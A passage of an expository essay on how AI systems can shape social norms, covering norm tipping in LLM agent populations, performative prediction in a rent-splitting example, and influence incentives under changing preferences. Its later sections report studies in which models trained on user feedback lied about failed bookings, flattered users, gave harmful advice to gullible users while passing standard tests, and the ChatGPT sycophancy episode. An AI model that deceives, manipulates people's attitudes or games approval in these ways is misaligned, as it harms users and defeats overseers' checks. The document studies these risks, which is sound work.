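The group preferences are stronger evidence than the reversals. Nothing in the literature on coordination games would lead a model to favour M over Q, whereas an agent that had learned in training to match its partners' recent choices would also switch when it kept meeting a committed minority. So the models' training data may well explain why and how they try to coordinate, but it does not explain which convention they reach or how firmly they keep to it.

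### How many committed agents it takes

Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of 25 per cent could overturn a convention among people, but no single figure applies to AI agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues waited until a population had settled on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always used the other. With one Llama model, 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, was enough to overturn the less favoured letter. With another, overturning the more favoured letter took 67 per cent. With Llama 3.1, populations that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

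The comparison between models is not exact, because the agents in the 2 per cent case remembered only three encounters while the others remembered five, and a shorter memory can lower the threshold. But other researchers have also found large differences between models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models tipped when 20 per cent of the agents were committed, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two never tipped at any share tested.

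The threshold also depends on which convention is being replaced and which is replacing it. *Indirect tipping* tested this with pairs of words, including names of emotions. For one such pair in populations of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3 per cent could replace one word with the other, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. These figures come from a mathematical model of very large populations, which the researchers checked against simulations. A change that a few agents cause may therefore take a majority to undo.

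Centola and colleagues' experiment could not have shown such an imbalance because the names it used were interchangeable. People may well show one with norms they care about. If so, we could not use the share of students needed to replace the room-size rule with equal shares to predict the share needed to bring the room-size rule back.

### Conventions that could not have turned out otherwise

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that the size of a group of agents affects which word it settles on and how strongly it favours that word. Larger groups are more predictable, and above a certain size the result is practically certain. That size ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

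Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that a convention is no longer a norm when the population is so large that it always settles on the same word. On their definition, a group has a norm if its members behave alike, if they keep this up by affecting something each has a stake in, and if similar groups could have settled on something else. The large population fails the last condition. The 24-agent naming game meets the definition, though only weakly because some letters were so strongly favoured. The definition refers only to behaviour, so it applies to machines without assuming that they have beliefs or attitudes.

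Anagnou and Salge report that the losing word is sometimes the kind of rival Lewis's definition requires, so the definition gives a different answer in those cases. A population that started with that word would keep it, even though no population starting from scratch would choose it.

Anagnou and Salge also point out that the agents in the naming game tried to match only because the experimenters' instructions gave them points for it. The results show that language models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but not which norms agents would develop if their instructions were only to "get a good deal".

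Some evidence suggests that models respond to social pressure without such a reward. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Bito and colleagues (2026) in which models voted in simulated meetings after hearing others argue for the opposite choice. Five of the six models showed social conformity, for example by siding with the others more often in named ballots than in secret ones. This looks like the effect of a normative expectation. But the other participants were only text in a prompt and could not react, so no group was maintaining a norm.

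### Which results apply to human norms

The experiments with mixed groups bear directly on human norms, because people had to decide whether to follow what the group was doing. But Chen and colleagues, like Centola and colleagues, studied a convention in the narrow sense. Mutzner and colleagues studied something closer to a social norm, but their single program did not change it. Neither mixed-group experiment shows that agents can change what people in a group think one ought to do.

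So far, the results from populations of agents apply only to conventions among machines. Yasseri and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses about mixed groups, which researchers must still test with people. The 2, 3, 63 and 67 per cent thresholds do not indicate how many agents it would take to change the rent custom, because the members who would have to switch are students with money at stake and a view of what is fair.

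A convention among AI agents could still become a human one if people left enough of their decisions to agents. Suppose most students in a town let their agents agree on how to split the rent, the agents settled on equal shares, and the students signed. Newcomers would then correctly conclude that most flats there split the rent equally. Their empirical expectations would have changed before anyone had argued that equal shares were fair. They might also come to think that others would disapprove of paying by room size, depending on how students reacted when somebody proposed it.

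## How a forecast of a norm can make itself true

Suppose the rent assistant begins every conversation by telling students how many people in the town accept equal shares. Its developers want the figure to be accurate and have no view on how anyone should split the rent. Students who read the figure will still adjust what they expect of one another, and some will change what they accept. When the developers later survey the town to check the forecast, they will be surveying people who have already reacted to it.

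### Whether a published forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). A forecaster could allow for people's reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

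Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered this argument for prices, and Herbert Simon answered it in the same year for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the predicted loser. They asked whether a public prediction could come true even though it changed what people did. Let θ be the published forecast of the share of students who accept equal shares, and let *R*(θ) be the share who accept them once they have seen it. The forecast is correct if *R*(θ) = θ. Such a value must exist if *R* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps:

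1. If the forecast is 0, the true share is 0 or more, so *R*(θ) − θ is at least 0.
2. If the forecast is 1, the true share is 1 or less, so *R*(θ) − θ is at most 0.
3. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, a continuous difference cannot get from one side of zero to the other without being exactly zero somewhere.

Let *a* now stand for the share of students who accept equal shares. Suppose that *a* is 0.2 if the assistant publishes nothing, and that every 10 points on the forecast add 5 points to acceptance:

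*a* = 0.2 + 0.5θ.

The forecast is correct when θ = 0.2 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.4. If the assistant announces that 40 per cent of students accept equal shares, then 40 per cent will accept them.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem described a series of failed forecasts, each corrected for the reaction to the last, that gradually get closer to what the public does. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood the theorem, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can work out 0.4 in advance and be right the first time.

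Knowing how people will react to a forecast is difficult. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe it. If half the students in the town ignored the figure, *a* would be 0.2 + 0.25θ. A forecast of 40 per cent would then produce 30 per cent, and the correct forecast would be about 27 per cent. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

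Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even where no correct private one does. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. Most people who follow a conventional norm are trackers, so a trusted assistant could publish a correct forecast for a town even if no private forecast could have been correct.

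### Retraining until the forecast comes true

Developers rarely know how people will respond to a model. They usually deploy it, collect new data and train it again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out what this repeated retraining leads to in *Performative Prediction*, named after their term for prediction that changes the outcome it predicts.

Their main device is the *distribution map*, written *D*(θ), which gives the data that will appear once someone deploys the model with parameters θ. In the rent example, θ is a single number and *D*(θ) is a population in which a share 0.2 + 0.5θ of students say yes to equal shares. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's loss on one piece of data *z*, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

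PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues then define two ways for a model to be good:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Training it again on those data would return the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data it would itself produce.

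Suppose the assistant's developers survey students every term and publish the percentage who say they accept equal shares as the forecast for the next term. The first forecast is 20 per cent, the level before any forecast was published. After reading it, 30 per cent of students accept equal shares, so the next forecast is 30 per cent. That forecast leads to 35 per cent, the one after it to 37.5 per cent, and the series settles at 40 per cent. The gap between the forecast and the actual percentage halves each term. At the end the forecast is exactly right, and twice as many students accept equal shares as would have without it.

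Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. For yes-or-no answers, the difference in the data is simply the difference in the share who say yes, so here ε = 0.5.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. For squared error it is 2.
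- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. For squared error it is also 2.

Each round of retraining fits the model to the current data, but deploying the new model changes the data again. The condition keeps that change small enough that each round brings the model closer to the stable point, multiplying the distance by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the example. For a forecast of a share, scored by squared error, the condition means raising the forecast by one point must change acceptance by less than one point. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases where breaking just one of the theorem's assumptions keeps retraining from ever settling.

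### The best score can go to a false forecast

The stable forecast of 0.4 is accurate, but it doesn't get the best score if the developers score the model on each student's answer. Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and take the squared difference between each answer and the forecast. The average is

*a*(1 − *a*) + (*a* − θ)².

The term *a*(1 − *a*) measures how divided the students are. It is largest when they split half and half, and no forecast can remove it without changing their views. The term (*a* − θ)² is the forecast's squared error. If *a* = 0.2 + 0.5θ, the two terms add up to 0.2 + 0.1θ.

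| Forecast | Share who then accept equal shares | Error from division among students | Error from the forecast being wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The performatively optimal forecast is therefore 0. It is 20 points too low, but it keeps acceptance at 20 per cent, where students' answers are easier to predict because they agree more with one another. Retraining moves the forecast away from 0. The forecast becomes more accurate every term, but the average error on individual answers rises from 0.22 to 0.24.

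The result depends on how the developers score the forecast. If they compared it with the overall share instead of with each answer, only the (*a* − θ)² term would count, and 0.4 would be both stable and optimal. This is close to what Grunberg and Modigliani studied. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stability and optimality differ in machine learning because its models predict individuals, usually imperfectly.

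Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk, *learning* (fitting the current data better) and *steering* (moving the population to where prediction is easier). Suppose the assistant's forecast has settled at 0.4 and it switches to 0. Its average error on the current students rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but once they have reacted to the new forecast, the error falls to 0.20. A model that only refits to the latest survey would never make this switch, but a system that planned to change attitudes might.

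Steering can also favour exaggeration. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, the stable forecast for one type of coin is 62.5 per cent, which matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is 66.7 per cent, although the true chance is then only 63.3 per cent. Overstating the chance of heads moves the true chance further from 50 per cent, just as a forecast of 0 keeps the students further from an even split.

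*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, discusses the same conflict for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions with probabilities. The oracle is assumed to maximise its score under a proper scoring rule, which makes honest probabilities the best policy as long as the answers don't affect the outcome. Squared error is such a rule, yet in the rent town it rewards a forecast of 0. As the title suggests, a training method that ignores a prediction's effect on the world leads instead to fixed points, predictions that the oracle still believes after making them. In the rent town, that method would make the forecast honest, but acceptance would still double.

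### When the accurate forecast is the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, but in the rent example that limit allows a distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges.

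This happens in the rent town if students respond slightly more strongly to the forecast. Let *a* = 0.2 + 0.6θ. The stable forecast is now 0.5, and half the students accept equal shares after reading it. The average squared error on individual answers is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is 0.20 for a forecast of 0, 0.20 for a forecast of 1, and 0.25 for the stable forecast. The only accurate forecast therefore has the worst score. Retraining from 0.2 moves the forecast to 0.32, then 0.392, and on towards 0.5, and the score gets worse each term.

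Miller and colleagues found the point at which this becomes possible. Performative risk is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, if ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the responses meet a further condition that linear yes-or-no responses satisfy. In the rent town, that threshold is 0.5. The original example is exactly at the threshold, so its risk is a straight line. With a response of 0.6, the curve bends downwards at both ends. When the response is between 0.5 and 1, developers could see retraining converge smoothly and have no sign that every other forecast would have scored better.

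Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber. The data never contradict it, because they are the data it brought about.

### Two accurate forecasts, or none

If students respond suddenly instead of gradually, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose few students want to be early supporters of equal shares, but nearly all will accept them once they seem common enough. Acceptance is 0.1 if the forecast is below 0.4, and 0.9 otherwise.

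Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are then both perfectly accurate. Each has an average squared error of 0.09 on individual answers, the lowest possible, so both are stable and optimal. If the assistant's first estimate is 0.39, the next survey finds 10 per cent and the forecast stays at 0.1. If the first estimate is 0.41, the forecast stays at 0.9. A difference of two percentage points in the first estimate therefore decides whether equal shares become the norm, and an auditor who checked later forecasts against surveys would find them accurate in either case. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, reports the general result that retraining can end at different stable points depending on where it starts.

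The score can break the tie, but for a reason unrelated to which way of splitting the rent students would prefer. If acceptance in the high state were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the error there would be 0.16, and a forecast of 0.1 would score better because students are closer to unanimous in the low state.

The step could also be reversed, as might happen if students want to be different. Acceptance of equal shares is then 0.9 if the assistant's forecast is below 0.4, and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is accurate, because acceptance jumps from above the forecast to below it at 0.4. The forecast with the lowest error is 0.4, which is 30 percentage points too high. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use a similar example to show why their theorem needs responses without jumps.

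### Forecasts that pass every check

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get round even this difficulty by choosing forecasts partly at random. Suppose the assistant gives each student in the town with the reversed step a separate figure, and each student responds only to the figure they see. It tells five eighths of students that 40 per cent accept equal shares, and the rest that 39.9 per cent do. If one in ten of the first group and nine in ten of the second accept equal shares, exactly 40 per cent of all students accept them. Anyone who treats the two figures as the same will conclude that the assistant is right.

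Perdomo's general result concerns *multicalibration*, a stricter form of accuracy. Roughly, a forecaster is multicalibrated if outcomes match forecasts on average, not only overall but also within many groups of people and at each level of the forecast. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently when predictions influence outcomes but not the characteristics the predictions are based on, however abruptly people respond. The method takes an algorithm that keeps its errors small even when an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, runs it for many rounds, and then picks at random among the forecasting rules it used.

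An observer who compared the resulting forecasts with outcomes would see what they would expect from someone who predicted well without influencing events. But Perdomo gives an example in which such a forecaster has nearly the worst possible performative risk, measured here by average squared error. In the example, the true chance of an event is always one percentage point closer to 50 per cent than the forecast. A forecast of 0 per cent makes the chance 1 per cent, and a forecast of 100 per cent makes it 99 per cent, so either forecast has an average squared error of 0.01. The forecaster who passes the checks instead alternates at random between 50 per cent and a slightly higher figure. This makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss and raises the average squared error to about 0.25.

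The checks in this example are limited because they must treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way. A tester who separated the 50 per cent forecasts from the slightly higher ones would find that each group was off by about one point, in opposite directions. In the rent town, separating forecasts of 40 from forecasts of 39.9 would reveal a gap of 80 points between the two groups of students, but hardly anyone would think of making that comparison.

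A forecaster can also build up a misleading record without randomising. Suppose the assistant has published 0.4 for years, and every survey has found that 40 per cent of students accept equal shares. The record would look the same whether the forecast had no effect or had doubled acceptance from 20 per cent. More surveys of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, because they all measure the response to the same forecast.

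The same problem arises in hospitals, with worse consequences. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model gives a high risk, the patient may die as a result, and the death counts as a correct prediction. Retraining the model on such cases reinforces the mistake. Models that predict which patients will need to return to hospital can have the reverse problem, because staff may respond to a warning by preventing the return, which makes a good prediction look wrong.

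### How strongly people respond

Whether these results matter for a real norm depends on the slope of the response. The slope of 0.5 in the first rent example is an assumption, and an experiment on opinion polls suggests a smaller one. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, told 234 people in the United States what percentage of Americans supported each of three policies. They chose the figure at random between 20 and 80 per cent, and asked people before and after how likely they were to vote for the policy in a referendum.

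Raising the reported support from 20 to 80 per cent raised people's own support by about 8 points on average, or roughly 0.14 points for each point of reported support. The rise was 13.5 points for free trade agreements, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, though either of the last two could have been due to chance. People who already had strong views changed their views least.

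With a slope of 0.14 and the same starting point of 20 per cent, the stable forecast in the rent town would be about 23 per cent, so publishing forecasts would add only three points. But Rothschild and Malhotra showed people a single figure and asked for their views almost immediately. They also asked about government policies, on which people can hold an opinion whatever others think. How flatmates split the rent depends much more on what they expect of one another, so the slope could well be steeper, though no one seems to have measured it for a norm.

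Measurements are scarce throughout the field. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the research since 2020 and know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying different models in the real world. Doing so would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical, and would cover only the models deployed. Most experiments use invented populations, or real data with an invented response added.

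This shortage makes it harder to find an optimal model than a stable one. Developers can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check that it is optimal, they need to know how every alternative would do on the data that alternative would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe many methods for finding optimal models, but these require either estimating the unknown response or exploring it by trying out different models. For a forecast of a norm, trying out models would mean publishing different figures and seeing how each one affected the town.

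### Why norms fit the theory badly

The convergence theorem assumes that similar forecasts produce similar populations, but when a group can tip, a small change in the forecast can produce a large change in the population. In the earlier town, students' thresholds for switching averaged 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and hardly anyone switched. If students there responded to a published figure as they would to switching they had seen for themselves, three forecasts would prove accurate once published: just under 1 per cent, about 14 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

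The response in that town has no jumps, so Grunberg and Modigliani's argument still applies, but it guarantees only that at least one accurate forecast exists. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because near 25 per cent each extra point on the forecast leads about four more students in every hundred to switch, four times the limit. If the developers started with an estimate of 13 per cent and kept retraining, the forecast would fall below 1 per cent, while if they started with 15 per cent, it would rise until almost everyone had switched. Perdomo's later result covers responses like this one, but it guarantees only that forecasts will match outcomes, which all three forecasts already do.

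The standard theory also leaves out a norm's history. It assumes that a population reacts to each model as if it were the first, so acceptance in the original rent example would return to 20 per cent as soon as the assistant stopped publishing. But once a whole town has switched, students can see that others split the rent equally, and they no longer need a forecast to know it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe newer versions of the theory in which the population changes gradually. Suppose only a fifth of students reconsider their views each year, and the assistant publishes a forecast of 0.4 from the start. After one year 24 per cent accept equal shares, and the forecast looks badly wrong. After ten years 38 per cent do, and it looks nearly perfect. Developers can use these versions to work out how long to wait before checking a forecast. But they usually evaluate a model by the population's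 final state, and assume that this state is the same wherever the population started, whereas a town that can tip has more than one possible final state.

Whether a forecast makes itself true also depends on whether it predicts people's own opinions or their estimates of other people's opinions. After the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, people's estimates of public support rose but their own support did not. Similarly, if the rent assistant forecasts students' private opinions, its figure may change what they expect of others and still turn out wrong. If it instead forecasts students' average estimate of support for equal shares, and every student believes the published figure, the forecast will be correct whether it is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

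## How an optimiser can meet a norm target by changing what people accept

The forecasts in the rent town changed what students accept even when their developers wanted only accuracy. A norm target directly rewards acceptance. Suppose that in each period the assistant proposes a rent split to every flat in the town, and its score is the share of students who call the proposal fair. Its developers hope it will raise its score by learning what students accept, but it could also do so by getting students to accept what it proposes. An objective has an *influence incentive* if a system can score higher on it by changing people's attitudes.

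### Side effects, selection and planning

An AI system can change what people accept without gaining anything from the change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that estimates their values. At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the estimate and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit present conditions.

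Nothing in these rules rewards the assistant for moving anyone. But its estimate is an average of the user's past values, so it pulls the user back towards what they used to think. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and one leaves out random variation and the influence of other people, the rules imply that users trail behind by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, users lag three times as far behind as they would without assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger *value lock-in*. People in the model also use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, so a user's values and an assistant's estimate can stay close to each other while both diverge from everyone else's values.

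Training can also select for influence. Suppose one way of describing equal shares happens to persuade students, who then rate the conversation highly. Training will reinforce that description, even if the system doesn't represent changing the norm as a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating internet text, and that training on human feedback may then give them an incentive to control the people who provide it.

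A system that *plans* influence predicts how its actions will affect students' attitudes, and chooses those actions because of that effect. Planning requires the most ability and would be the hardest to stop, because a planner could try another argument if one failed. The planner may also be a person. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how developers could influence the people who give feedback so that their preferences fit the training method's assumptions.

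### Whose judgement earns the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows a person's preferences to change, whereas most training methods treat them as fixed. It starts from the standard model of a decision-maker, a *Markov decision process*, in which a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. It then adds the person's evaluative state, *h*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *h* as well as *s*. The paper calls this model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*.

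The same action can now earn different rewards depending on which state of the person judges it, so the developers must choose one. Over a horizon of *H* steps, two of the possible choices are:

- *Real-time scoring*, which judges each step by the person's state at that step: the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *h*ₜ).
- *Initial-state scoring*, which judges every step by the person's state at the start: the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *h*₀).

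In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first hates conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. Under real-time scoring, which judges each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, the first two steps cancel out and the third puts the system ahead, so for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to show Bob conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect use real-time scoring, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

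Initial-state scoring protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, because the system then scores best by leaving him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, the system scores best by keeping him one, and by converting him back if he ever changes his mind. Initial-state scoring also doesn't always remove the incentive to change someone. For example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that scores by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, which will change his attitudes.

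The formalism doesn't determine which influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that one can keep the numbers in Bob's example and change the story so that the influence seems welcome. An assistant that persuaded a town to stop charging foreigners double rent could have the same scores as one that spread conspiracy theories.

### How long it takes to pay

Carroll and colleagues suggest that *h* could also stand for the combined preferences of a group, so real-time scoring can apply to the rent norm. Suppose that 70 per cent of students accept the room-size split and 30 per cent accept equal shares. If the assistant proposes the room-size split, it scores 0.7 in every period. If it promotes equal shares, it scores 0.3 for three periods. By then the norm has changed and everyone accepts equal shares, so it scores 1.0 in every later period.

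Over *H* periods, following the old norm earns 0.7*H*. Changing it earns 3 × 0.3 + (*H* − 3) × 1.0, or *H* − 2.1. The totals are equal at seven periods, when each is 4.9, and changing the norm earns more over any longer horizon. At eight periods, changing the norm earns 5.9 and following it earns 5.6, and at twenty the totals are 17.9 and 14.

More generally, let *k* be the number of periods the change takes, *c* the score lost in each of them, and *g* the score gained in each period afterwards. Reshaping pays when

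*H* > *k*(1 + *c*/*g*).

In the example, *k* is 3, *c* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.3.

| Change to the example | Horizon must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 7 periods |
| Students change their minds after one period | 2.3 periods |
| They take six periods | 14 periods |
| Promoting equal shares earns 0.6 at first, not 0.3 | 4 periods |
| It earns nothing at first | 10 periods |
| Only 80 per cent accept the new norm | 15 periods |
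| Only 70 per cent accept it | Never pays |
| The attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the assistant then goes back to earning 0.7 | 11 periods |
| The assistant could earn 0.9 by fitting its proposal to each flat | 21 periods |

Reshaping what people accept becomes worthwhile over a shorter horizon when the assistant has more influence or gives up less to do it. The last row suggests a way to weaken the incentive to reshape without restricting the assistant. The better the assistant can do by finding out what each flat accepts, the less it gains from making everyone accept the same thing.

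The assistant in this example has no preference for equal shares. It would promote any norm that more students could be brought to accept, because it is easier to score well in a town that agrees. The false forecast discussed earlier was performatively optimal for much the same reason. If the town has a tipping threshold, the size of the assistant's influence also matters more than it appears to from the table. The assistant would go through three bad periods and gain nothing if its campaign ended just short of the threshold.

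Initial-state scoring would always use the students' original attitudes to score the assistant's proposals, so equal shares would still score 0.3 and the assistant would gain nothing by promoting them. But if the students later came to prefer equal shares for reasons of their own, the room-size split would still score 0.7 and the assistant would keep proposing it.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive only if *every* best policy makes people's attitudes develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The rent target therefore creates one at eight periods but not at seven, where following the norm does equally well. They also consider cases where a particular action permanently moves someone from one evaluative state to another. They prove that real-time scoring then creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon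 if the system can get a higher average score per step after the move than the best it can get without influence.

The assumption that the new norm is permanent is a strong one for a university town, where new students keep arriving. The assistant loses 1.2 in total over the three periods of promotion and gains 0.3 in each period under the new norm, so the change has to last more than four periods to be worth making.

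Shortening the horizon would remove the incentive in the rent example, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and leaves too little time for some other influence to be worthwhile. It can also hide the harms of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead will show clickbait because users lose trust only later, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Influence can raise the reward even within a single exchange if the user gives the rating at the end. The system might talk a student out of the room-size split in ten minutes, and the student might then approve of the advice.

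### The first tests for hidden incentives

A learner doesn't necessarily act on the incentives in its objective. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published early tests of when learners do. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training.

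They built two tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could detect. They called these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

In the prediction task, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The false guess adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now but reduces the error later. A learner fails the test if it makes the false guess.

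In the other task, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating in one round adds a point to the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected, and it failed the task if it mostly cooperated.

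Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests but often failed when combined with *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The individual learners were still short-sighted, but this selection kept those whose earlier behaviour had made their present task easier. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures.

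Replacing population-based training with another outer procedure, which adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over several steps, also produced failures. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, produced them even with no outer procedure. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because its current move was usually the same as its previous one and it attributed the previous move's effects to the current one.

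Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although the programs still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

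Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests further and drove some types of reader away faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. The researchers had programmed the simple simulated readers so that their interests would shift, so the simulation shows how a training method can increase an existing tendency to shift, but not how large that tendency is in real readers.

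### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues extended this question to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

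Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to say that failed flight bookings had succeeded, and to agree with users about politics, however extreme their views. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that.

In one experiment, a model came close to changing the users who rated it. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who did enjoyed it, and so gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users took the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the other experiments, the model mostly exploited weaknesses users already had. A user who believes a false report about a booking, for example, still has the same standard for a good booking.

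When only 2 per cent of simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice about their problems, the model also learned to recognise them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 per cent of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and tried to talk users out of travelling.

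In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when models competed for an audience. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and reinforced the versions that 20 simulated people preferred. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to as much as 4.8 per cent. For the other, a version of Llama, the share fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 per cent, though its election messages became more misleading. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. The simulated audience kept the same personalities throughout, so the models could gain by persuading it but not by changing its tastes.

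A deployed system gave a milder version of the same result in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the small group of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, relaying *New York Times* reporting, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled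 them when the tests showed that users kept coming back.

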